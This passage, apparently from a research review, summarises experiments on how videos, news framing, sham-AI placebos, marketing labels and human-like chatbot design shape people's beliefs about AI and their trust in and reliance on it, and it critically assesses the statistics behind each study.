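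People who had watched the tool video gave the highest ratings for trust in a model's outputs (4.77 out of 7), and people who had watched the companion video gave the lowest (4.31). The companion group had also credited models with the most thought and feeling. The machine and no-video groups fell in between. Only the difference between the tool and companion groups was reliable, so the study doesn't show that either video changed trust compared with watching no video.

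The tool video may have raised trust for reasons other than the word "tool". It gave practical advice and ended with a message about the importance of knowing how to get reliable information from a model. Its viewers also felt more confident than the no-video group that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39 against 4.70).

Watching any of the short videos made people more confident in their ratings of the 40 capacities. Average confidence was 4.95 among people who watched a video and 4.47 among those who didn't, though the average ratings were about the same in both groups.

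### Eight questions with Theta

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task from earlier work by Kim and colleagues to measure reliance. Participants answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot whose answers the researchers had generated beforehand with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each question had two possible answers. One question was whether the human brain is smaller or bigger than it was 100,000 years ago (it is smaller). Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves.

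The companion video again raised belief in mental capacities. But the videos made almost no difference to how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| Video | Agreement with Theta |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

This is good evidence that the videos had no large effect on overall agreement, but it does not rule out a small one. Participants who rated models' cognitive capacities more highly agreed with Theta somewhat more often. In the first study, the companion video raised those ratings by about half a point. If the association were causal, a rise of that size would increase agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points. Such an effect would have been very hard to detect, because the confidence interval around each group's agreement rate extended roughly 5 points either way. The companion video might also have had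 two effects that cancelled out, if it made Theta seem cleverer but its answers less trustworthy.

### Contradictions and errors

The machine video made people less likely to agree with self-contradictory answers. Its viewers agreed with 57% of them, compared with 62% across all four groups, which implies about 64% in the other three. They agreed with consistent answers slightly more often than average (87% against 85%), so they seem to have paid more attention to whether an answer contradicted itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

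A careful reader can find a contradiction in a text without knowing anything about the subject, but finding a factual error requires checking the text against the facts. One of Theta's correct answers stated that people can dive at Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica, then that the government has completely banned diving there, and then that tour companies run dives. One of its wrong answers stated consistently that the water is too deep for recreational divers. A reader who judges by consistency will reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one.

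In this experiment, self-contradictory answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones, so a contradiction was not evidence of an error. If 50 of 100 self-contradictory answers are right, and the machine video lowers acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 7 percentage points, viewers reject 3.5 more wrong answers and 3.5 more right ones. Overreliance falls by 7 points, underreliance rises by 7 points, and the number of correct final answers stays the same.

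Across all participants, people agreed with self-contradictory answers about 23 points less often than with consistent ones, but their accuracy was 45% on both. The paper's appendix doesn't break accuracy down by video, so there is no evidence that the machine video helped people get more answers right.

Participants were correct 67% of the time when Theta was right and 25% when it was wrong, or about 46% overall. They would have scored 50% by accepting every answer Theta gave. The researchers had picked questions outside common knowledge, and many of the true answers sound unlikely. Participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong (80%) than when it was right (71%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their hunches may have been worse than no information, and a video about language models in general could not have corrected a hunch about a specific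 fact such as brain size.

Watching for contradictions would help users more if real chatbots contradicted themselves mainly when they were wrong. If 80% of self-contradictory answers to yes-or-no questions were wrong, for example, users who rejected 7 more of every 100 such answers would reject 5.6 wrong answers and 1.4 right ones. Watching for contradictions would still not help them find errors in consistent answers.

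### Promises of competence and warmth

Two earlier experiments found stronger effects, mainly on how people rated a chatbot after using it. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested two theories that make opposite predictions about the effect of a flattering description. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so high expectations lead to good reviews. Contrast theory predicts that high expectations lead to disappointment, because people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of them.

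In the main experiment, 260 people planned a holiday by chatting with what they thought was an AI agent. Before the chat, they saw a metaphor for the agent. The researchers chose metaphors that differed in warmth and competence, the two main qualities by which people judge one another. A toddler, for example, seems warm but not competent, while a shrewd executive seems the opposite. A hidden person typed the agent's replies without knowing which metaphor the participant had seen.

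The results supported contrast theory for competence. Participants who had seen a low-competence metaphor found the agent more usable, were more willing to adopt it and wanted to cooperate with it more than those who had seen a high-competence one. The agent was always a human, so it performed at a human level whichever metaphor participants had seen. The results supported assimilation theory for warmth, as people who expected a warm agent viewed it more favourably and talked to it for longer.

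A company that followed this advice and compared its product to a toddler would have trouble finding customers. In another of Khadpe and colleagues' studies, people who had not yet used a system were more drawn to systems described as highly competent and warm. Exaggerated claims may therefore attract users who then give up on the product, much as people who expected perfect automation abandoned it after seeing it fail.

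Chen and colleagues found weak signs of the same disappointment in their second study, which used text from a real language model. Some participants rated mental capacities before they used Theta and others afterwards. The average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.83 before use and 5.41 after in the companion group, and 5.33 before and 4.79 after in the tool group. But ratings did not fall reliably across all participants, and the analysis was exploratory. Theta was also wrong half the time, which would have disappointed almost anyone. Contrast theory implies that a stronger model should disappoint people less, even with the same advertising.

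### A chatbot that cares, or one that deceives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) varied what people were told about a chatbot's motives instead of its abilities. They told one group that a mental-health chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. The 310 participants then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour and decided whether they would recommend it to a friend. About half talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the others talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

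Participants then rated how trustworthy the chatbot was, from 1 to 7:

| What the researchers said about the chatbot | Trust in the GPT-3 chatbot | Trust in ELIZA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is caring | 5.13 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 2.02 |

With GPT-3, the gap between the caring and manipulative descriptions was 1.3 points, or about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect for a short statement. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated the same chatbot's mental-health advice higher (4.52 against 3.58). The descriptions made no difference with ELIZA, because participants strongly agreed that it often made no sense.

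People were less likely to believe a negative description of the AI than a positive or neutral one. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told the AI was caring believed it, compared with 79% of those given a neutral description and 44% of those told it was manipulative. A pleasant half-hour conversation with the AI may have persuaded the rest of the last group that the warning was false.

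The gap in trust is much wider when participants are grouped by the motive they ended up thinking the chatbot had. With GPT-3, the trust rating was 5.17 among those who thought the chatbot was caring and 2.38 among those who thought it was manipulative. Comparing participants by the description they were given is better evidence of how descriptions affect trust, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random. Participants formed their own final opinion of the chatbot's motives, and a bad conversation could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

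The same problem affects the study's best-known claim, that expectations reinforce themselves because a chatbot responds in kind to a friendly or hostile user. Here too, users were grouped by their final opinion of the chatbot. MIT News reports that conversations grew more positive when users believed the chatbot was caring and more negative when they believed it was manipulative. The supplementary tables from Pataranutaporn and colleagues support the negative finding better. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot manipulative, the tone of both sides' messages became significantly more negative during the conversation by both scoring methods. Among those who thought it caring, the users' messages did not become more positive, and the chatbot's did so significantly by only one method.

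Experiments since then have given smaller and less consistent effects on trust.

### Progress, risk and a recipe for tiramisu

News coverage can present the same finding about AI as progress or as a risk. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) tested both kinds of article on German adults in August 2025. In their first experiment, 862 people read about a study in which a chatbot gave better answers to patients' questions than doctors did. One version emphasised the benefits, and the other emphasised the uncertainty and possible harm. Each article also described the chatbot in human-like terms (warm and empathetic), machine-like terms (precise and objective) or plain terms.

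Silva Luna and colleagues report that the progress article raised trust by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale. This figure applies only to the articles with plain wording. Adding up the coefficients in their statistical model gives the level of trust for each version, relative to the plain risk article, for a reader with average AI competence:

| Wording about the chatbot | Risk article | Progress article |
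| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0 | +0.43 |
| Human-like | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

Readers of the plain risk article trusted the chatbot less than readers of the other five versions, who all reported similar trust. Averaged over the three wordings, the progress article raised trust by only about 0.14 points. Readers of the risk article who were also told that the chatbot was precise and objective trusted it as much as readers of the progress article did. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that such details reassure people who have just read about risks but are redundant for those who have read about progress.

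In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, framed as progress or risk, and then chatted with a working chatbot about brain-computer interfaces. This time the framing made no reliable difference to trust in the chatbot (0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.32). The progress article reduced fear, which was associated with slightly higher trust, but this indirect effect was only 0.05 points.

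The effect of a news story may disappear once people can judge an AI for themselves. But the results could also be due to the article and the conversation being about different topics, or to the two experiments using different articles. A story about chatbots giving medical advice might well affect how someone treats a chatbot's medical advice an hour later.

Many participants also seem to have answered carelessly, which tends to hide real differences. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed about three-quarters of the respondents in each experiment, so the researchers relaxed it to five blocks.

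Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, found that reading a narrative about AI had no effect on trust. At the University of Siena, they divided 280 Italians into three groups. One read a human-centred account of AI's history and development, another read a technical account of its performance, and the third read a recipe for tiramisu. Before rating hypothetical AI systems in six situations, participants had to answer at least four of six comprehension questions correctly or repeat the stage, so inattention is a less likely explanation for the lack of effect.

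Trust in these systems did not differ significantly between readers of the AI texts and readers of the recipe (p = 0.20). Willingness to follow the AI did not differ significantly either, averaging 4.25 after the human-centred text, 4.51 after the technical text and 4.30 after the recipe. The AI's task mattered far more. People trusted it most with insurance, less with medicine and least with personal relationships. Enock and Margetts's British respondents also trusted chatbots least on relationships. A general text about AI may have little influence on people who have already decided that it handles insurance well and relationships badly.

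### When a description changes behaviour

Two recent experiments report effects on reliance. In one, Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025, *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*) studied 592 people making decisions about electricity tariffs whose prices change over time. The researchers described an AI system's autonomy and ability to learn in positive or negative terms while keeping the facts the same.

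Praising the system's ability to learn raised people's trust in it, and their reliance rose with that trust. Praising its autonomy reduced reliance, but not by changing trust. A company that advertised an AI as able to act on its own could therefore put some customers off, and a survey of trust would not show why. "Positive framing" is also too broad a category, because praise for different qualities can have opposite effects on reliance.

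In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) told some users about an AI's values instead of its abilities. They asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts, such as a piece about a favourite food or a request for leave. As participants typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept with the Tab key. Some participants first saw bar charts of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance of family, work and religion. The researchers made the charts from GPT-4o's answers to questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs.

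The AI's suggestions made up 36% of the finished text in the group that did not see the charts and 24% in the group that saw them and went straight on to writing, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The second group's texts also resembled one another less. The share of suggestions that participants accepted did not differ significantly (7.7% against 8.7%), so the groups may have differed mainly in how much they wrote themselves or later deleted.

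There are two reasons to treat this result with caution. First, the comparison group answered a 15-question survey about their own values before writing, while the group with the large fall answered it afterwards, so the difference could come from the charts or from not having taken the survey first. Second, another group answered the survey, saw the same charts and then wrote, and in this cleaner comparison the fall in reliance was not significant. Gao and colleagues think the survey weakened the effect by leading this group to compare the AI's values with their own.

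Second, the statistical test seems to have counted each person's two texts as independent, since its degrees of freedom match 158 texts from 79 people. But someone who relies on suggestions in one text will probably do so in the other, so the result is less certain than it looks.

If the charts do reduce reliance, it is unclear whether that is an improvement. A text about a favourite food has no correct answer, so the 36% can't be called overreliance. A writer might prefer to use more of her own words, or she might waste time on a request for leave that the AI could have finished well.

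### Effects on belief, trust and behaviour

The table groups these results by what the researchers measured. A dash means that the result of interest lies in another column.

| Study | Description | Belief about the AI | Trust or other attitude | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khadpe and colleagues | Metaphors of high or low competence and warmth | – | High competence lowered willingness to adopt | Longer chats after warm metaphors |
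| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Caring, neutral or manipulative | 44% to 88% accepted the description | 5.13 (caring) against 3.81 (manipulative) with GPT-3, no effect with ELIZA | Tone worsened among people who suspected manipulation |
| Guidi and colleagues | Human-centred or technical text | – | No significant effect | – |
| Strunk and colleagues | Praise or criticism of autonomy and learning | – | Praise for learning raised trust | Praise for autonomy lowered reliance |
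| Silva Luna and colleagues | Progress or risk | – | +0.43 with plain wording, about 0 otherwise or after a chat | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Machine, tool or companion | 2.76 (companion) against 2.40 | 4.77 (tool) against 4.31 (companion) | Overall agreement between 74% and 77% |
| Gao and colleagues | Charts of the AI's values | – | – | AI-written share fell from 36% to 24% in one group |

Belief is the easiest of the three to change, partly because the questions used to measure it closely resemble the message. Someone who has just heard that language models understand people can repeat it a minute later. Deciding whether to accept an answer also depends on what the answer says. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, self-contradiction changed agreement by about 23 percentage points, while the largest difference between any two videos was about 2.

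How much people believe an AI has a mind is also a poor measure of how accurate they expect it to be. The companion video increased belief in a mind without increasing trust. Researchers who measured only how human-like people thought an AI was could predict an increase in overreliance that doesn't occur, or miss overreliance on a plain machine that people think is infallible.

Descriptions can, however, change behaviour as well as beliefs. Strunk and colleagues found an effect on reliance that trust did not explain, and Gao and colleagues found an effect on writing. In both studies, people learned something about what the AI would do or favour in the task ahead, whereas the videos were about language models in general. More specific descriptions may influence decisions more, but no experiment here compared general and specific descriptions of the same system.

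### One message in one sitting

All these experiments tested a brief exposure, and most measured its effects within the hour. Outside the laboratory, people encounter hundreds of claims about AI over several years, many of them contradictory. Repeated claims could have a larger effect than one video. People could also become so used to such claims that another one makes no difference, which might be why the texts about AI had no more effect than the tiramisu recipe.

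The experiments also gave every participant the AI. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study could not choose whether to consult Theta, but real users can, and Khadpe and colleagues found that promises of competence attract them. If an advertisement persuades 30% more people to use a chatbot without changing how they treat its answers, the number of wrong answers accepted rises by 30%, as does the number of right ones. A study of agreement rates would find no effect, because the share of wrong answers that users accept stays the same.

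The messages were artificial, too. Chen and colleagues matched the length, style and narrator of their videos so they could attribute any difference to the content. Real messages come from a company, a newspaper or a friend, and people weigh the source. The companion script was close to real marketing because the researchers drew on the website of Replika, a companion app advertised as an "AI companion who cares". But few advertisers would use the machine video's account of next-word prediction, so its effect when answers contradicted themselves is better evidence about education than about advertising.

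Finally, Chen and colleagues excluded anyone with more than basic knowledge of AI from their first study, and anyone who used language models more than twice a week from their second. This made it easier to detect an effect of the videos, since newcomers have fewer fixed opinions. But it leaves open how the videos would affect regular users, who made up about two-thirds of Enock and Margetts's British sample.

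Silva Luna and colleagues included experienced users and found that people with higher "AI competence" trusted AI more but were about as sensitive to framing as everyone else. This is a reason to doubt that familiarity protects people from a persuasive article. However, the competence index combined knowledge of AI, use of it and a favourable attitude towards it. An enthusiast who knows little and a sceptic who knows a lot could get the same score, so the result doesn't show whether knowledge alone makes a difference.

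## Experiments in which the AI is fake

In the experiments with Theta, participants could react both to what they had heard about the chatbot and to what it wrote. In a stricter design, researchers tell people that an AI will help them with a task, then give them the task without any AI. This *sham AI* can't improve anyone's results, so if people do better, or think they do, the cause must be the description, the expectations they brought with them, or something else that comes with the story, such as a webcam that seems to watch them.

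Sham-AI experiments borrow the idea of a placebo from medicine, where a sugar pill can ease pain in a patient who expects it to. In a drug trial, some patients take the drug and others take a placebo, nobody knows who has which, and the drug has to work better than the placebo. Most sham-AI experiments compare a sham AI with no AI, to measure the effect of expectation alone. Suppose people rate their own performance at 3 out of 7 without help, 4 with a sham AI and 4.5 with a working one. Someone who compared only the working AI with no help, as in an ordinary product test, would attribute the whole gain of 1.5 points to the AI, although expectation accounted for 1 of them.

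### Word puzzles and a watching webcam

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people 45 seconds to unscramble each word in a series of puzzles. They recruited 369 people for their first experiment and analysed 255, after dropping those who misunderstood the instructions or solved almost nothing. One group expected no help. A second heard that an AI would choose easier puzzles after mistakes and harder ones after correct answers. A third heard that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and match the puzzles to their stress. All three groups got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

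The story about mistakes raised people's expectations of their own performance, but the webcam story did not do so reliably (p = 0.086). After the puzzles, the group told the story about mistakes still rated its performance higher than the group without help did. Actual scores were about the same, at 71% correct with the story about mistakes, 68% with the webcam story and 71% with neither.

Participants could have checked whether a wrong answer brought an easier puzzle, as they had been told it would, but it seems that few did. Kosch and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken an easy puzzle after a mistake as confirmation and been less struck by a hard one.

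The second experiment had 100 new participants, and the analysis included 75 of them. Each person attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam story and 40 without it, in an order that varied between participants.

| | With the sham AI | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles people expected to solve, of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Puzzles they solved, of 40 | 24.5 | 24.3 |

This time the webcam story did raise expectations, and people still rated their performance higher with the sham AI after using it. Their ratings fell with experience, but by a similar amount in both conditions, so the gap remained. Kosch and colleagues call this lasting belief the placebo effect of AI.

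People predicted their scores with the sham AI almost exactly, but their predictions for unaided work were about three puzzles too low. The story therefore led them to credit a machine with results they could get on their own, without making them overestimate their scores.

### What the correlation does not prove

In the first experiment, people who expected to do well solved more puzzles (r = 0.25). Kosch and colleagues take this as partial support for an effect on performance. But they randomly assigned only the descriptions, so the correlation could arise because people who are good at word puzzles usually expect to do well and then do. The correlation was stronger in the webcam group (0.40) than in the group without help (0.12), which might mean that belief in the AI mattered. But with about 80 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

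The second experiment controls for differences in general skill by comparing each person's results with and without the sham AI. People who expected more from the AI condition also did better in it, relative to their other score (r = 0.28). Practice could explain this. Participants made their second forecast after trying 40 puzzles, so a person who was improving and met the sham AI second would both expect a higher score with it and get one. People who believed in the AI might also have tried less hard when they thought they were working alone, which would have lowered their score in that condition without raising their score with the sham AI.

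A small real benefit is still possible. If the correlation were entirely causal, expecting three extra puzzles would have raised the average score by about 2 percentage points. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of almost 6 points either way, so the experiment would probably not have detected an increase that small.

### An AI that is supposed to make people worse

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to produce the opposite effect, a nocebo, in which an expectation of harm does harm. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second before a scribble covered it, then pressed a key to say which of two letters, such as E or F, it had been. They did this 400 times with electrodes on their fingers. For half of the trials, the screen indicated that an AI was active and adjusting the pace to their stress, and for the rest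 that it was off.

Before the task, 31 people read that the AI had improved earlier users' performance and was "reliable". Another 33 read that it had worsened performance, raised stress and was "unreliable" and "risky". Both groups expected to do better with the AI. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without. They actually got about 180 right either way, so they again underestimated themselves, especially when they thought they had no help.

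Kloft and colleagues conclude that people expect AI to help regardless of what they read about it, but the evidence that the negative text had no effect is weaker than this suggests. Readers of the negative text rated their performance with the AI 0.46 points lower on a 7-point scale than readers of the positive text did, with a 95% interval from 1.00 lower to 0.06 higher. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

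The study also found a small change in behaviour. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average when the AI was supposedly active and 611 when it was off, and were right 90.1% of the time against 89.4%. To explain this, Kloft and colleagues used the *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a quick choice as the build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate *v* is how fast the evidence builds up, and *α* is the distance between the boundaries. If the evidence starts halfway between them and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

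P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αv)).

A more cautious person has a larger *α*, which makes answers more accurate but slower. A higher drift rate, *v*, makes them both more accurate and faster. Participants improved in both accuracy and speed, so caution alone can't explain the result. When they thought the AI was active, the fitted model gave a higher drift rate and slightly more caution, so they seemed to take in information faster.

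This finding is fragile. The difference in speed was 0.12 standard deviations. If each of the 58 people in this analysis counts once, that is about 0.9 standard errors from zero, well within the range of chance. The result looks firmer in the paper because the analysis used about 22,500 responses, and its model of reaction times seems to have let people differ in overall speed but not in how the AI story affected their speed. Practice had a larger effect, making people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half than in the first.

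Even if the change was real, expectation may not have caused it. Afterwards, only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, while 27 said they had been partly suspicious and 10 said they had not believed in it at all. Yet Kloft and colleagues report that the effect did not depend on belief. People might try harder when they think a system is tracking their performance.

### Correcting hype with words

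People may have ignored the negative text because they hadn't read it properly. Kloft and colleagues tested this online with 90 new participants, who all read the text and answered questions about it. Of these, 46 had to answer every question correctly before they could continue, while the other 44 could continue whatever they answered.

| Expectation with the AI active | No correct answers required | Correct answers required | Neutral value |
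| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall performance (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 4.59 | 4 |
| Speed (0 to 100) | 70 | 61 | 50 |
| Extra correct answers, of 200 | 20 | 3 | 0 |

When people had to understand the negative text, it lowered their expectations, but not as far as the text described. They still expected to be faster with the AI, even though they had learned that it made people worse. Many explained their estimates with a general belief about AI. In 50 of the 90 explanations about speed, people wrote that AI is powerful or would help them, and in only 9 did they write that it would get in the way.

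This result suggests that a paragraph of text may not undo years of advertising. A correction may have little effect on people who skim it, and even people who understand it may give up only part of what they already believe. Similarly, in the earlier experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, fewer than half of the people warned that the chatbot was manipulative believed the warning.

But the online study has limits as a test of corrections. Both groups read the same text, so the study measures the effect of making people understand a warning, not the effect of the warning itself. Having to give the right answers may also have shown participants what the researchers wanted to hear. Participants also had reason to doubt the warning, since few companies would release an assistant that makes its users perform worse. People may more easily accept a correction such as "this tool often invents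 legal cases", because it concerns only one function.

A sham AI also gives no answers to accept or reject, so the study can't show whether a correction would help people tell right answers from wrong ones or only make them accept fewer answers, whether right or wrong.

### Horoscopes and invented AI predictions

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Microsoft used a sham AI that did produce output. They had 238 people fill in a short zodiac questionnaire and a personality test, then play an investment game with $10,000 of pretend money. Each person then received three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from astrology, personality psychology and an AI that had analysed their behaviour.

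The researchers had written the predictions in advance. The predictions from the three sources opened differently but otherwise told each participant the same thing. Half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns, and half read that they were impulsive and would earn less than average.

Among people who received the flattering version, the prediction attributed to AI scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity, which is the statistical model's estimate for a typical woman with a bachelor's degree. The prediction attributed to astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while the one attributed to a personality test scored about the same as the AI's.

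Lee and colleagues' conclusion that people generally found the invented predictions convincing holds for the flattering ones. The unflattering version scored 1.19 points lower for validity, which puts the unflattering AI prediction at about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis, reports the difference between flattering and unflattering predictions as a second study. It uses the same 238 people and ratings as the first, so it is a further analysis of one experiment, not a replication. The thesis gives the gap in validity ratings as 36%, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1, so the gap in points is easier to interpret.

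Several traits predicted how valid people found the AI prediction. The table shows the approximate change in the rating for someone one standard deviation above average on each trait, calculated from the published coefficients.

| Trait | Change in validity rating (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- |
| Belief in the paranormal | +0.4 |
| Favourable attitude to AI | +0.3 |
| Interest in one's own investing behaviour | +0.3 |
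| Age | −0.2 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.2 |
| Analytic thinking style | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Self-rated gullibility | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Familiarity with the source of the prediction | about 0 (not significant) |

Analytic thinkers were no more sceptical than other people and, if anything, were less so. People who said they knew more about AI, astrology or personality psychology were no more sceptical either. These results give little reason to expect that clever or well-informed users will recognise an empty claim.

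The best-known result is that people who believed the horoscope also tended to believe the AI. Lee and colleagues present this as a sign of "rational superstition", a trust in AI that resembles faith more than judgement. A simpler explanation is that all three predictions made the same claim about the same person, so anyone who thought "yes, I am a rational investor" had a reason to rate all three highly. Some people also rate everything highly.

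The predictions may also have been right, even though they weren't based on the participants' data. For example, a cautious investor who reads that she is rational may be right to agree. The experiment shows that people will accept a flattering description from a machine that has done no analysis, but it can't show how often they would accept a false one. Participants also didn't have to invest money based on the description.

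### The "AI-assisted" mouse

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested a claim taken from real marketing. Some companies sell computer mice as "AI-assisted" when the AI is only a button that opens a chatbot. *AI washing* is this practice of exaggerating how much AI a product contains. In the experiment, 28 students used the same ordinary mouse three times. Once they knew it was ordinary, once they thought that AI was smoothing the cursor's path, and once they thought that AI was adjusting it to signals from a sensor under their other hand.

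Participants clicked on targets of different sizes at different distances. Fitts' law, a standard rule for such movements, gives the difficulty in bits as log₂(2*D*/*W*), where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* its width. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives a combined score for speed and accuracy.

| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
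| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Bits per second | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 39 | 38 | 36 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 83 | 83 | 73 |

Only people's expectations changed reliably, rising by about 2 points. However, the question asked them to compare the mouse with the other versions just after they heard that it had AI, so their answers partly repeated what they had been told. People gave the version with the most elaborate story the lowest usability rating, perhaps because they had to keep one hand on a sensor, but the difference was not significant in the more suitable statistical test.

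Participants' ratings after use did not show the lasting belief that Kosch and colleagues found, and people who expected more did not perform better. Yet in interviews, participants described the mouse with "predictive AI" as smoother and faster, and one said it required smaller hand movements. Nobody suspected a trick, so a company could collect sincere praise from users like these for a feature that does not exist.

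With 28 students, the experiment could rule out only fairly large effects. Von Felten and colleagues describe mixed results in the literature, with some studies finding faster reactions under a sham AI and others finding no change. They also cite work closer to the question of reliance, in which Leffrang and Mueller found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice.

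### From sham helpers to chatbots

The puzzle helper and the mouse were supposed to work in the background, but a chatbot's work appears on the screen, where users can judge some of it for themselves. This limits how much a description can influence them. ELIZA's replies, for example, made so little sense that praising its motives had no effect. Because users see the output, researchers also can't replace a chatbot with nothing. The nearest equivalent is to give people the same chatbot under different labels.

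Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, had 365 British participants choose between two models before using one. One model was labelled with five stars for performance and the other with three, but both were GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. When they added an energy label that favoured the three-star model, the share of participants choosing it rose from 5% to 39%.

Among those who saw the energy label, people who chose the three-star model were less satisfied than the others (a median of 5.33 out of 7, versus 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 versus 5.33). They wrote about as many prompts as the others, though the study had little power to detect a difference. Klesel and Messer call the lower ratings a placebo effect. But participants chose their own model, and someone who gives up performance to save energy may already think less of AI.

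According to the subtitle of *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of language models reflect expectations more than performance. If so, a chatbot's satisfaction scores partly measure its advertising. This fits the sham-AI results, in which people who had no help reported that they had done better with the sham AI.

The sham experiments are weaker evidence about whether people will accept a chatbot's wrong answers. A participant loses nothing by believing that a puzzle helper works, because she still has to solve every puzzle herself. With a real chatbot, the same belief could lead her to stop solving them. An experiment by Villa and colleagues, cited by Kloft and colleagues, offers some support for this. People who expected a great deal from a sham AI took more risks.

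## Experiments on how the interface presents the AI

People can form an opinion of a chatbot's ability from the product alone. They may take a university's logo as a sign that experts have approved it, and a fluent answer as a sign that it is correct. Sham-AI experiments describe an AI to participants but don't give them one. Other experiments use an actual AI and vary its manner, its branding or its place on the screen. They measure whether the AI seems human, whether people trust it, and whether they follow it when it is wrong. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a design can change one without changing the others.

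### Seeming human and being trusted

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found that a chatbot's warmth made it seem human and its competence made people trust it. They instructed a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, which gave nine combinations. The 58 participants, mostly young adults, each talked to all nine versions and rated them from 1 to 7.

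| Change from minimal to maximal | Seeming human | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 |

A chatbot instructed to be incompetent gives poor answers, so much of the effect of competence on trust may come from people sensibly noticing that the answers are poor. Warmth had a smaller effect on trust, and going from medium to maximal warmth made no reliable difference to either rating.

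Another 57 people talked to chatbots that varied in empathy. A chatbot that seemed to share users' feelings struck them as more human but no more trustworthy, while one that seemed to understand their feelings struck them as both more human and more trustworthy. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), a study of older adults, reports that the source an assistant cited affected how intelligent it seemed but had no detectable effect on how empathetic it seemed. The source's effect on trust and reliance depended on the assistant's conversational personality.

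*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger studies, with 3,500 people in ten countries. All four researchers did the work at Google, which sells its own chatbot. In the first study, 1,100 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, almost 68% rated it at least somewhat humanlike and 75% rated it conscious. But when people explained in their own words what had or hadn't seemed human, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Asking people about consciousness in a questionnaire may therefore produce beliefs they would not have thought to express.

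The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Some participants used a chatbot with a human name, a human emoji, casual wording and varying reply speeds. Others used one that was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions. The rest used a chatbot with both sets of cues or with neither.

People whose chatbot had both sets of cues rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a 5-point scale than people whose chatbot had neither. They did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. They also did not trust it more, as measured by a game with real rewards in which they could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot. Trust differed by 0.002 standard deviations between the two groups, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2. The humanlike version increased the number of messages per conversation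 by 0.25 standard deviations.

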